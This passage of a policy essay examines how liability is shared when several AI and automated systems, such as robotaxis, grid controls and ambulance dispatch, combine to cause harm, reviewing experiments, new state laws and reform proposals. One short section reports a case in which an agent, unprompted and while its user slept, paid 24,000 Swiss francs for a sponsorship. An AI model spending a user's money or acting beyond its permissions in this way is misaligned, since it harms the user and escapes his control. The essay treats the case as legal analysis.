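Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share moves to the victim or the user. Of the 97 judgements that blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed leakage in the sense that the company didn't simply absorb the AI's share. But this figure includes judgements by people like the second participant, who treated the AI much as courts treat a bankrupt defendant. After allowing for proportional increases, the researchers found leakage in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). Blame moved only to the victim in ten of these, only to the user in 13, and to both in three.

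The lower figure is better evidence that people treat victims and users unfairly. The higher figure matters only if the company should bear all the blame for its machine. There is a good argument that it should, because American employers are already liable for their employees' entire share of fault. Otherwise, a company would reduce its liability by replacing a worker with an AI agent.

Liability rules had little effect on how participants assigned fault. In the third phase, about two-thirds of participants learned a rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence or a 51% threshold. The researchers expected some of them to adjust their fault percentages so that the victim would get more money. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but taken together, they made a result on the victim's side of the cut-off 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from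 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Participants crossed a cut-off in only 10 of 258 judgements under these rules, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Those who crossed one and gave reasons didn't mention the money. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story mentioned no such promise. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before.

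This is weak evidence that juries ignore the consequences of their findings. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of almost 15 points for the 51% threshold. Under contributory negligence, only 23% of the relevant judgements started in the range the researchers considered suitable for testing the rule. Participants also worked alone and all had university degrees, whereas real jurors deliberate and come from a wider population. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that real juries were less likely to put more than 50% of the fault on victims when doing so would bar the claim. That study compared states, so other differences between them may explain the result.

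Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception for states that otherwise use several liability. Two or more parties who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause an indivisible harm would be jointly and severally liable. Victims would then be less likely to lose money when jurors move blame from the machine to a user who can't pay. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic substances. The researchers admit that the exception might slow down small AI companies and wouldn't help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements.

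The proposal would probably not cover the ambulance case, because the grid controller and the dispatch system follow fixed rules, and a model that drives a car is not generative AI in the usual sense. A better exception for disasters would depend on how many organisations' systems combined to cause the harm, whatever technology they used. The experiment's cases are also very different from a disaster, since they involve one AI system and a victim who was often careless. In an emergency, people might instead blame the ambulance driver for the machines' failures, as Elish's account of moral crumple zones would predict, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

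### New laws in California and Colorado

California's Assembly Bill 316 (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, twelve days after the San Francisco blackout. Under it, a robotaxi company can't escape liability by arguing that the car itself chose to stop, and the programmer of Matthias's Mars rover couldn't use the defense that the rover made the fatal decision by itself.

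Under this law, the family must still prove that the company is liable, and the company may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. It could argue that a blackout on that scale was unforeseeable, or that the dispatch operator was more careless. The law applies only to AI, which California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A relay with a fixed limit probably doesn't qualify, but its owner would have little chance of persuading a court that the relay had acted independently.

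Anita Srinivasan argues in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the law is written for a single AI system with an identifiable developer. She says that if one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third, the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence. This seems overstated, because its wording covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, which could include all three companies. She argues more convincingly that losing the defence doesn't settle how a court should divide the fault. Without a record of the instructions and data that passed between the agents, a court would have no evidence to base the percentages on.

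She wants regulators to require a log of every handover between agents and a way to trace each agent to its developer. She also asks legislators to choose an allocation rule, such as joint and several liability, proportional shares or a presumption against the developer of the agent that coordinates the others. The logs would help with software agents that send each other instructions, but not in the ambulance case, where the systems never exchange a message.

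From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will govern lawsuits over unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring, that automated systems materially influence. Courts must divide liability between the system's developer and the company that deployed it according to their relative fault. The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules on it in place. A developer is liable only if the deploying company used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

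None of this applies to a delayed ambulance, but one provision addresses a problem that could follow any accident. A powerful developer might accept 50% of the fault in court and then use its contract to make the deploying company reimburse it. Colorado voids such clauses when they cover damages for the developer's own discriminatory conduct, and it protects developers from deploying companies in the same way. Both can still buy insurance. In most other disputes, companies are largely free to agree before an accident which of them will bear the cost.

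## Should responsibility be shared out afterwards, or assigned to someone in advance?

Courts mostly divide a loss after it happens, using whatever evidence survives. Some reformers want to keep this approach but improve the evidence, while others want legislators to decide before any accident who will pay. We can compare their proposals by asking whether victims get paid, whether the party that could prevent the harm has a reason to do so, and whether people will still tell investigators the truth.

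### Why paying a share can mean taking too little care

Suppose that accidents in which the three systems interact cost patients $900,000 a year on average. Each operator could cut these losses by $200,000 a year with a precaution that costs $100,000 a year, so all three precautions are worth buying. But if the operators split the losses equally, regardless of how much care each took, an operator that spent $100,000 on the precaution would reduce its own bill by only a third of $200,000, or about $67,000. None would buy the precaution, and patients would suffer $600,000 of avoidable losses every year.

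The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982 for teams that share what they produce. If the shares always add up to exactly the total, no way of dividing it gives every member a full incentive to make an effort. The same is true when they share a loss. An operator gains the full $200,000 from its own precaution only if it pays the whole loss. If all three operators did that, they would together pay three times what the patients lost, and a government would have to collect the extra as a fine.

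A rule based on fault avoids much of the problem without extra payments, because an operator that takes proper care owes nothing. In this example, a careless operator's share is at least $300,000, so all three would spend the $100,000. But a court has to know what proper care was. It can fairly easily judge whether a company employed enough remote assistants, but would find it much harder to say which of three companies should have noticed that their delays added up.

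Holding each operator fully liable can also make companies spend too much on precautions. In the ambulance case with independent delays, the patient would have died even without the dispatch system's 8-minute delay. If the dispatch operator had to pay in full for every such death, at an average cost of $500,000 a year, it would choose to spend $400,000 a year on eliminating its delay, although this would save nobody. Companies also waste money when one precaution would be enough but each buys its own because it doesn't know the others' plans.

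Another approach puts the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) argues that for AI agents this is often the developer, who controls the design and the training data. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that developers may resist because they can't anticipate how customers will use an agent. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and customers divide the risk by contract, once the law is clear about who is initially liable.

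Relying on contracts to assign responsibility works poorly in the ambulance case, because the patient has no contract with the robotaxi company and the operators may have none with each other. There may also be no single least-cost avoider, meaning one party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Saving the patient required cutting more than 8 of the 23 minutes. The fleet operator could have done this alone, but the cheapest solution might have been for the grid and dispatch operators to act together.

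### Keeping fault and improving the evidence

The most cautious reformers would largely keep the existing rules on fault. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that modern machines record accidents in such detail that courts can work out who was at fault without new liability rules. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself.

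Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, develops a similar idea for AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A court using Yao's method would ask four questions about this step, all of which the agent's log should answer:

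1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the agent have permission to take the step?
4. Did it take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation?

The sponsorship was a means to the user's goal, but he had never approved the expense. The developer may be liable if it set no spending limit, and the user may share the fault if he knowingly gave the agent free use of his money. If an agent abandons the user's goal and pursues another, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable.

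This method would identify little fault in the ambulance case, because all three systems did what their operators had authorised. Yao assumes one user and one agent, and expects evidence about several agents to be more complicated. Yao also wants agents to get a person's confirmation before any high-risk action, including one that affects third parties. This safeguard could make a disaster worse. Waymo's cars followed a similar rule at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out, and their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the staff.

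A more general objection is that the company with the most to lose from a log is often the one that keeps it. Yao answers that courts should hold missing or selective logs against that company, either by assuming the missing records would have been damaging or by making the company disprove its fault. That is a good answer when one company failed to keep a record, but it doesn't help when three complete logs still leave out how the systems affected each other. Yao also concedes that the framework doesn't determine how victims get paid if the liable party has no money.

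### A presumption against the coordinator

When AI agents from several companies work on one task, a coordinating agent often splits up the work and chooses other agents to do it. Anita Srinivasan points out that no person may have chosen the resulting combination. The usual rules for products made of several parts fit this situation badly because they assume that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance. One of the three options she offers legislators is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise.

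Gabison and Xian find some support for this in existing law. If an agent selects other agents for parts of a job, a court may ask whether the person or company behind it was careless in supervising them. Haykel suggests a different trigger for a presumption. A victim would show that the harm happened because an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practices. The developer would then have to prove that it had complied or, if no standards existed, that it had reasonable safeguards.

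A presumption against the coordinator would give victims an obvious first defendant, but the ambulance case has no coordinator. The dispatch system comes closest because it chose the route, but it didn't control the cars or the traffic signals. Presuming its operator responsible would make the ambulance service pay first, even though its delay made no difference to the outcome if the delays were independent.

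The presumption might also discourage coordination, because a company that becomes liable by organising other companies' systems may prefer to leave them uncoordinated. The best reply is that the company can escape liability by proving that it supervised those systems carefully. That defence depends on courts recognising good supervision, which will be difficult until there are standards for it.

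### Treating several companies as one enterprise

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, proposes strict liability for the small group of accidents in which a driverless car causes harm that nobody can reasonably attribute to the car's design or manufacture. He argues that innocent victims should not bear such losses, and that companies can spread the cost through their prices. Strict liability would also save the expense of looking for a fault that may be impossible to find. He gives the example of Toyota, which faced tens of thousands of complaints about cars accelerating by themselves. Engineers couldn't identify a specific defect, but Toyota paid $1.3 billion to settle owners' claims for financial losses. Vladeck thinks Toyota may have decided that fighting every case would cost more.

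To decide who pays, he adapts "common enterprise" liability, under which courts can hold interrelated companies jointly liable for each other's actions. The carmaker, the programmers and the makers of the sensors would all be liable because they worked towards a common end, building a driverless car. Nobody would have to prove that any of them was careless, whereas the exception that Nguyen and colleagues propose for generative AI would require such proof.

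The robotaxis in the ambulance case stopped as their designers intended, so Vladeck's proposal would not cover them. If legislators extended it to all three operators, the family could collect the full $1,000,000 from any of them. The obvious objection is that the three are not an enterprise, since they share no product or profits and never agreed to cooperate. Two robotaxi companies on the same street would be rivals. A robotaxi company also can't choose the city's grid operator, whereas a carmaker can choose its sensor supplier and agree with it on how to divide any losses.

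An American case from 1972, *Hall v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours*, is a partial answer. Blasting caps had injured children in separate accidents, and it wasn't clear which company had made each cap. A federal judge in New York let the claims proceed against almost the entire industry, partly because the manufacturers had left some safety work to their trade association. On this reasoning, rivals can be liable as a group if they jointly controlled the risk. The same reasoning might cover robotaxi companies that had agreed on a common rule for dark traffic signals, but not the grid and dispatch operators. It would also give companies a reason to avoid agreeing on safety rules.

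### Choosing one payer in advance

Nuclear law assigns responsibility before an accident happens. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for nuclear damage, even if it did nothing wrong, a rule called channelling. Victims can't sue the company that designed the reactor, but they don't have to find out whether the design was at fault. The operator must carry insurance, and countries may limit the total it owes. The operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for this or somebody caused the damage on purpose.

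Japan had to apply its own channelling rule after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A 1961 law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, solely liable, with no limit on the amount. The law excuses operators after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not accept that this exception applied. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation. Its insurance for the plant was ¥120 billion, about 1% of that, so the state had to keep funding the company. Thousands of people sued the companies that supplied the reactors, but Japanese courts rejected their claims because the rule made only TEPCO liable.

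Some American scholars want a similar system for cars. A proposal published by the Cato Institute would replace claims against careless drivers and over defective cars with a single system of carmaker liability covering all cars on public roads. *The Future is Almost Here*, in the Virginia Law Review, defends another plan for manufacturer responsibility, arguing that cars rather than drivers will soon cause most accidents.

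In the ambulance case, legislators might require the operator of any driverless car that blocks an emergency vehicle to pay for the resulting harm. The robotaxi company would owe the full $1,000,000, and the family would only need to show that the blockage contributed to the death. But the grid and dispatch operators would then have no financial reason to improve their systems. A nuclear operator can address this by demanding safety measures from its suppliers, but a robotaxi company can't tell the utility which traffic signals to keep lit.

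It would be better to assign the first payment to one company in advance and settle the final division later. The robotaxi company would pay the family immediately and could then claim contribution from the other two operators if they had been careless. The companies would still argue about causation and fault, but the family wouldn't have to wait for the result.

### California's Wildfire Fund

A compensation fund collects money in advance, usually from the companies that create a risk. California set up its Wildfire Fund in July 2019, six months after PG&E filed for bankruptcy. If a participating utility's equipment starts a fire, the utility pays the first $1 billion of claims in a year, and the fund reimburses it for the rest. The state's utilities commission later decides whether the utility acted prudently, and if not, the utility must repay some or all of the money.

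The California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, published these figures in August:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original capacity to pay claims | About $21 billion |
| Money received by 30 June 2026 | $14.7 billion |
| Money paid out by then, for fires in 2019 and 2021 | $1.13 billion |
| Estimates of insured losses from the Eaton fire of January 2025 | $7 billion to $22.8 billion |
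| New account for fires since 19 September 2025 | Up to $18 billion, but no assets yet |
| Amount needed for a 75% chance of lasting 20 years | $36 billion |

The Eaton fire, which destroyed 9,400 structures near Los Angeles, could therefore use up the original fund by itself. The fund can borrow against future charges on electricity bills, but those charges are already part of the $21 billion. Utility customers and shareholders are supposed to contribute equally to the new account, which will lapse if the administrator hasn't activated it by the end of 2028.

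One strength of the fund is that it can pay before investigators establish the cause. The Eaton fire qualified after Southern California Edison, the local utility, settled one claim and a court approved the dismissal of the case. The official investigation was still unfinished in June 2026.

The fund reimburses utilities rather than victims, so victims depend on how quickly the utility settles. Edison opened a direct-payment programme in October 2025. *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon and Morikawa, 2026) found that the programme made offers an average of 36 days after a claim was substantially complete, and that people accepted about 80% of them. After two earlier fires, setting up the rules for mediation alone took more than two years.

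But a year after it opened, the programme had received claims for only 25% of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed structure. Some people thought they could get more in court, and Carollo reported complaints that participants had to give up their lawsuits. Tens of thousands of parties are still suing. The first trial is due in January 2027. A judge has refused to let Edison avoid a trial on one of the central claims, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026).

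A fund for autonomous systems could charge operators according to the size of their fleets or networks. It could pay the patient's family within weeks and later recover money from any operator that had been careless. The strongest objection is that a single disaster can produce more claims than the fund can pay. Vladeck mentions an American fund for children injured by vaccines, which gets its money from a tax on vaccine sales. Those injuries are scattered over time, so the fund's managers can plan for them, but an earthquake might produce thousands of claims in a day. The usual reply is that the state could lend to the fund or guarantee it, which would leave taxpayers bearing part of the risk.

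The other common objection is that operators will take less care if a fund covers their losses. California relies on the $1 billion first payment and the prudence review to prevent this. A robotaxi company would need a much lower first payment, since a claim for one death would otherwise never reach the fund. The prudence review is slow. PG&E applied in November 2025 for a decision about the fires of 2019 and 2021, and the commission wasn't due to propose one for another year.

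Deciding who pays can be as contentious as deciding who is at fault. In August 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dropped a plan to reduce the utilities' wildfire costs after lawmakers refused to shift them to insurers and survivors (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026, *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan*).

### Will people still tell the truth?

If compensation depends on fault, employees have a reason to say as little as possible. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without making them sue since 1974, but until 2005 patients with some medical injuries still had to show that a health worker had made an error. Parliament removed this requirement partly because looking for errors made health workers reluctant to cooperate. California's prudence review could make Edison's engineers similarly reluctant, because what they tell investigators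 may influence how much the company has to repay.

Legislators could also offer companies legal protection in return for openness. Haykel describes two such bills from 2025. California's Senate Bill 813 would have given AI developers a defence against injury claims if a private body had audited and certified them. The federal RISE Act would have shielded developers who published detailed documentation from liability for errors when professionals such as doctors used their products. Haykel warns that certifiers who need developers as customers may compete by being lenient, and that an audit can go out of date within months. Victims would also lose part of their claim, which does not happen under just culture because it protects only individual employees.

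The proposals would treat the ambulance case roughly as follows:

| Proposal | Does the family get paid? | Who has a reason to prevent the delay? | Can people afford to be honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing by fault, with better logs | Only if it proves fault and the operators have money | Each operator, if courts can say what care it owed | Less so, because admissions are evidence of fault |
| Presumption against the coordinator | More easily, but only if there is a coordinator | Mainly the coordinator | The coordinator can, if it was careful |
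| Common enterprise | Yes, by any member | All three, though each may leave it to the others | Yes, until they argue about shares |
| One payer | Yes, if the payer has enough money | Mainly the payer | Yes, unless it can claim from the others |
| Compensation fund | Yes, while the money lasts | Those who pay first or must repay | Yes, until a review of their conduct |

### Duties before the disaster

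All these proposals concern money, and none gives anyone the job of finding out beforehand that three tolerable delays add up to a fatal one. Legislators and regulators could create that job directly.

Companies may be reluctant to volunteer for joint disaster exercises, because once they have seen their systems interact badly, they can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen such a failure. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the electric utility PG&E and licenses robotaxi services, so it is well placed to make both take part in the same exercise. Exercises can identify the right problems, but they don't ensure that anyone fixes them. In July 2004, Louisiana officials rehearsed for an imaginary hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before they had finished the resulting plans. A regulator should therefore also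 set deadlines for fixing the problems an exercise reveals.

The evidence is strongest for agreeing in advance how systems should behave when something goes wrong. German rules once made small solar installations disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, just above the normal 50. This was harmless while such installations were rare, but they became so common that disconnecting them all at once could have destabilised the European grid. In 2012 the government ordered changes to more than 300,000 installations so that they would disconnect at different frequencies. Nobody can prove that this prevented a blackout, but engineers could calculate how much power would otherwise have been lost at once.

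Aviation regulators also agreed on a priority rule after the Überlingen collision. In 2003 ICAO changed its procedures to make clear that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. NHTSA could similarly require robotaxis that get stuck to leave a lane clear for emergency vehicles. Specifying that result would be safer than making every company use the same software, because one flaw in shared software might make all their robotaxis fail together.

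Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but a car can block an ambulance without crashing. The agency could extend the requirement to blockages and publish the data. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems since 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers have submitted more than two million reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This is good evidence that people will report problems when they are unlikely to be punished for it, although it is hard to measure how many accidents the reports have prevented.

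Some work towards the logs and traceable identities that Anita Srinivasan wants has already begun for software agents. She notes that the US standards agency, NIST, made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, and that technical standards for recording agents' actions already exist.

A state legislature could name a coordinator in advance by giving a city's emergency management department access to live data from the grid and the robotaxi fleets, and the power to give both operators orders during an emergency. Naming a safety lead among AI agents helped when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. The closest evidence from real disasters comes from the Incident Command System, which fire agencies in California developed after the fires of 1970. It gives one commander authority over everyone at the scene, whichever agency they work for. Federal officials made it the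 national standard in 2004. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined its use by search and rescue teams in nine disasters and concluded in 2006 that it works best among people who already know each other's routines. A robotaxi company that has never trained with the fire department would therefore gain less from it.

A coordinator also needs enough information and a reason to do the job well. ERCOT was already coordinating the Texas grid when Winter Storm Uri struck, and the Texas Supreme Court later held that it was immune from suit. If legislators put a public body in charge, they should decide at the same time whether victims can sue it and, if not, who will pay them when it fails.
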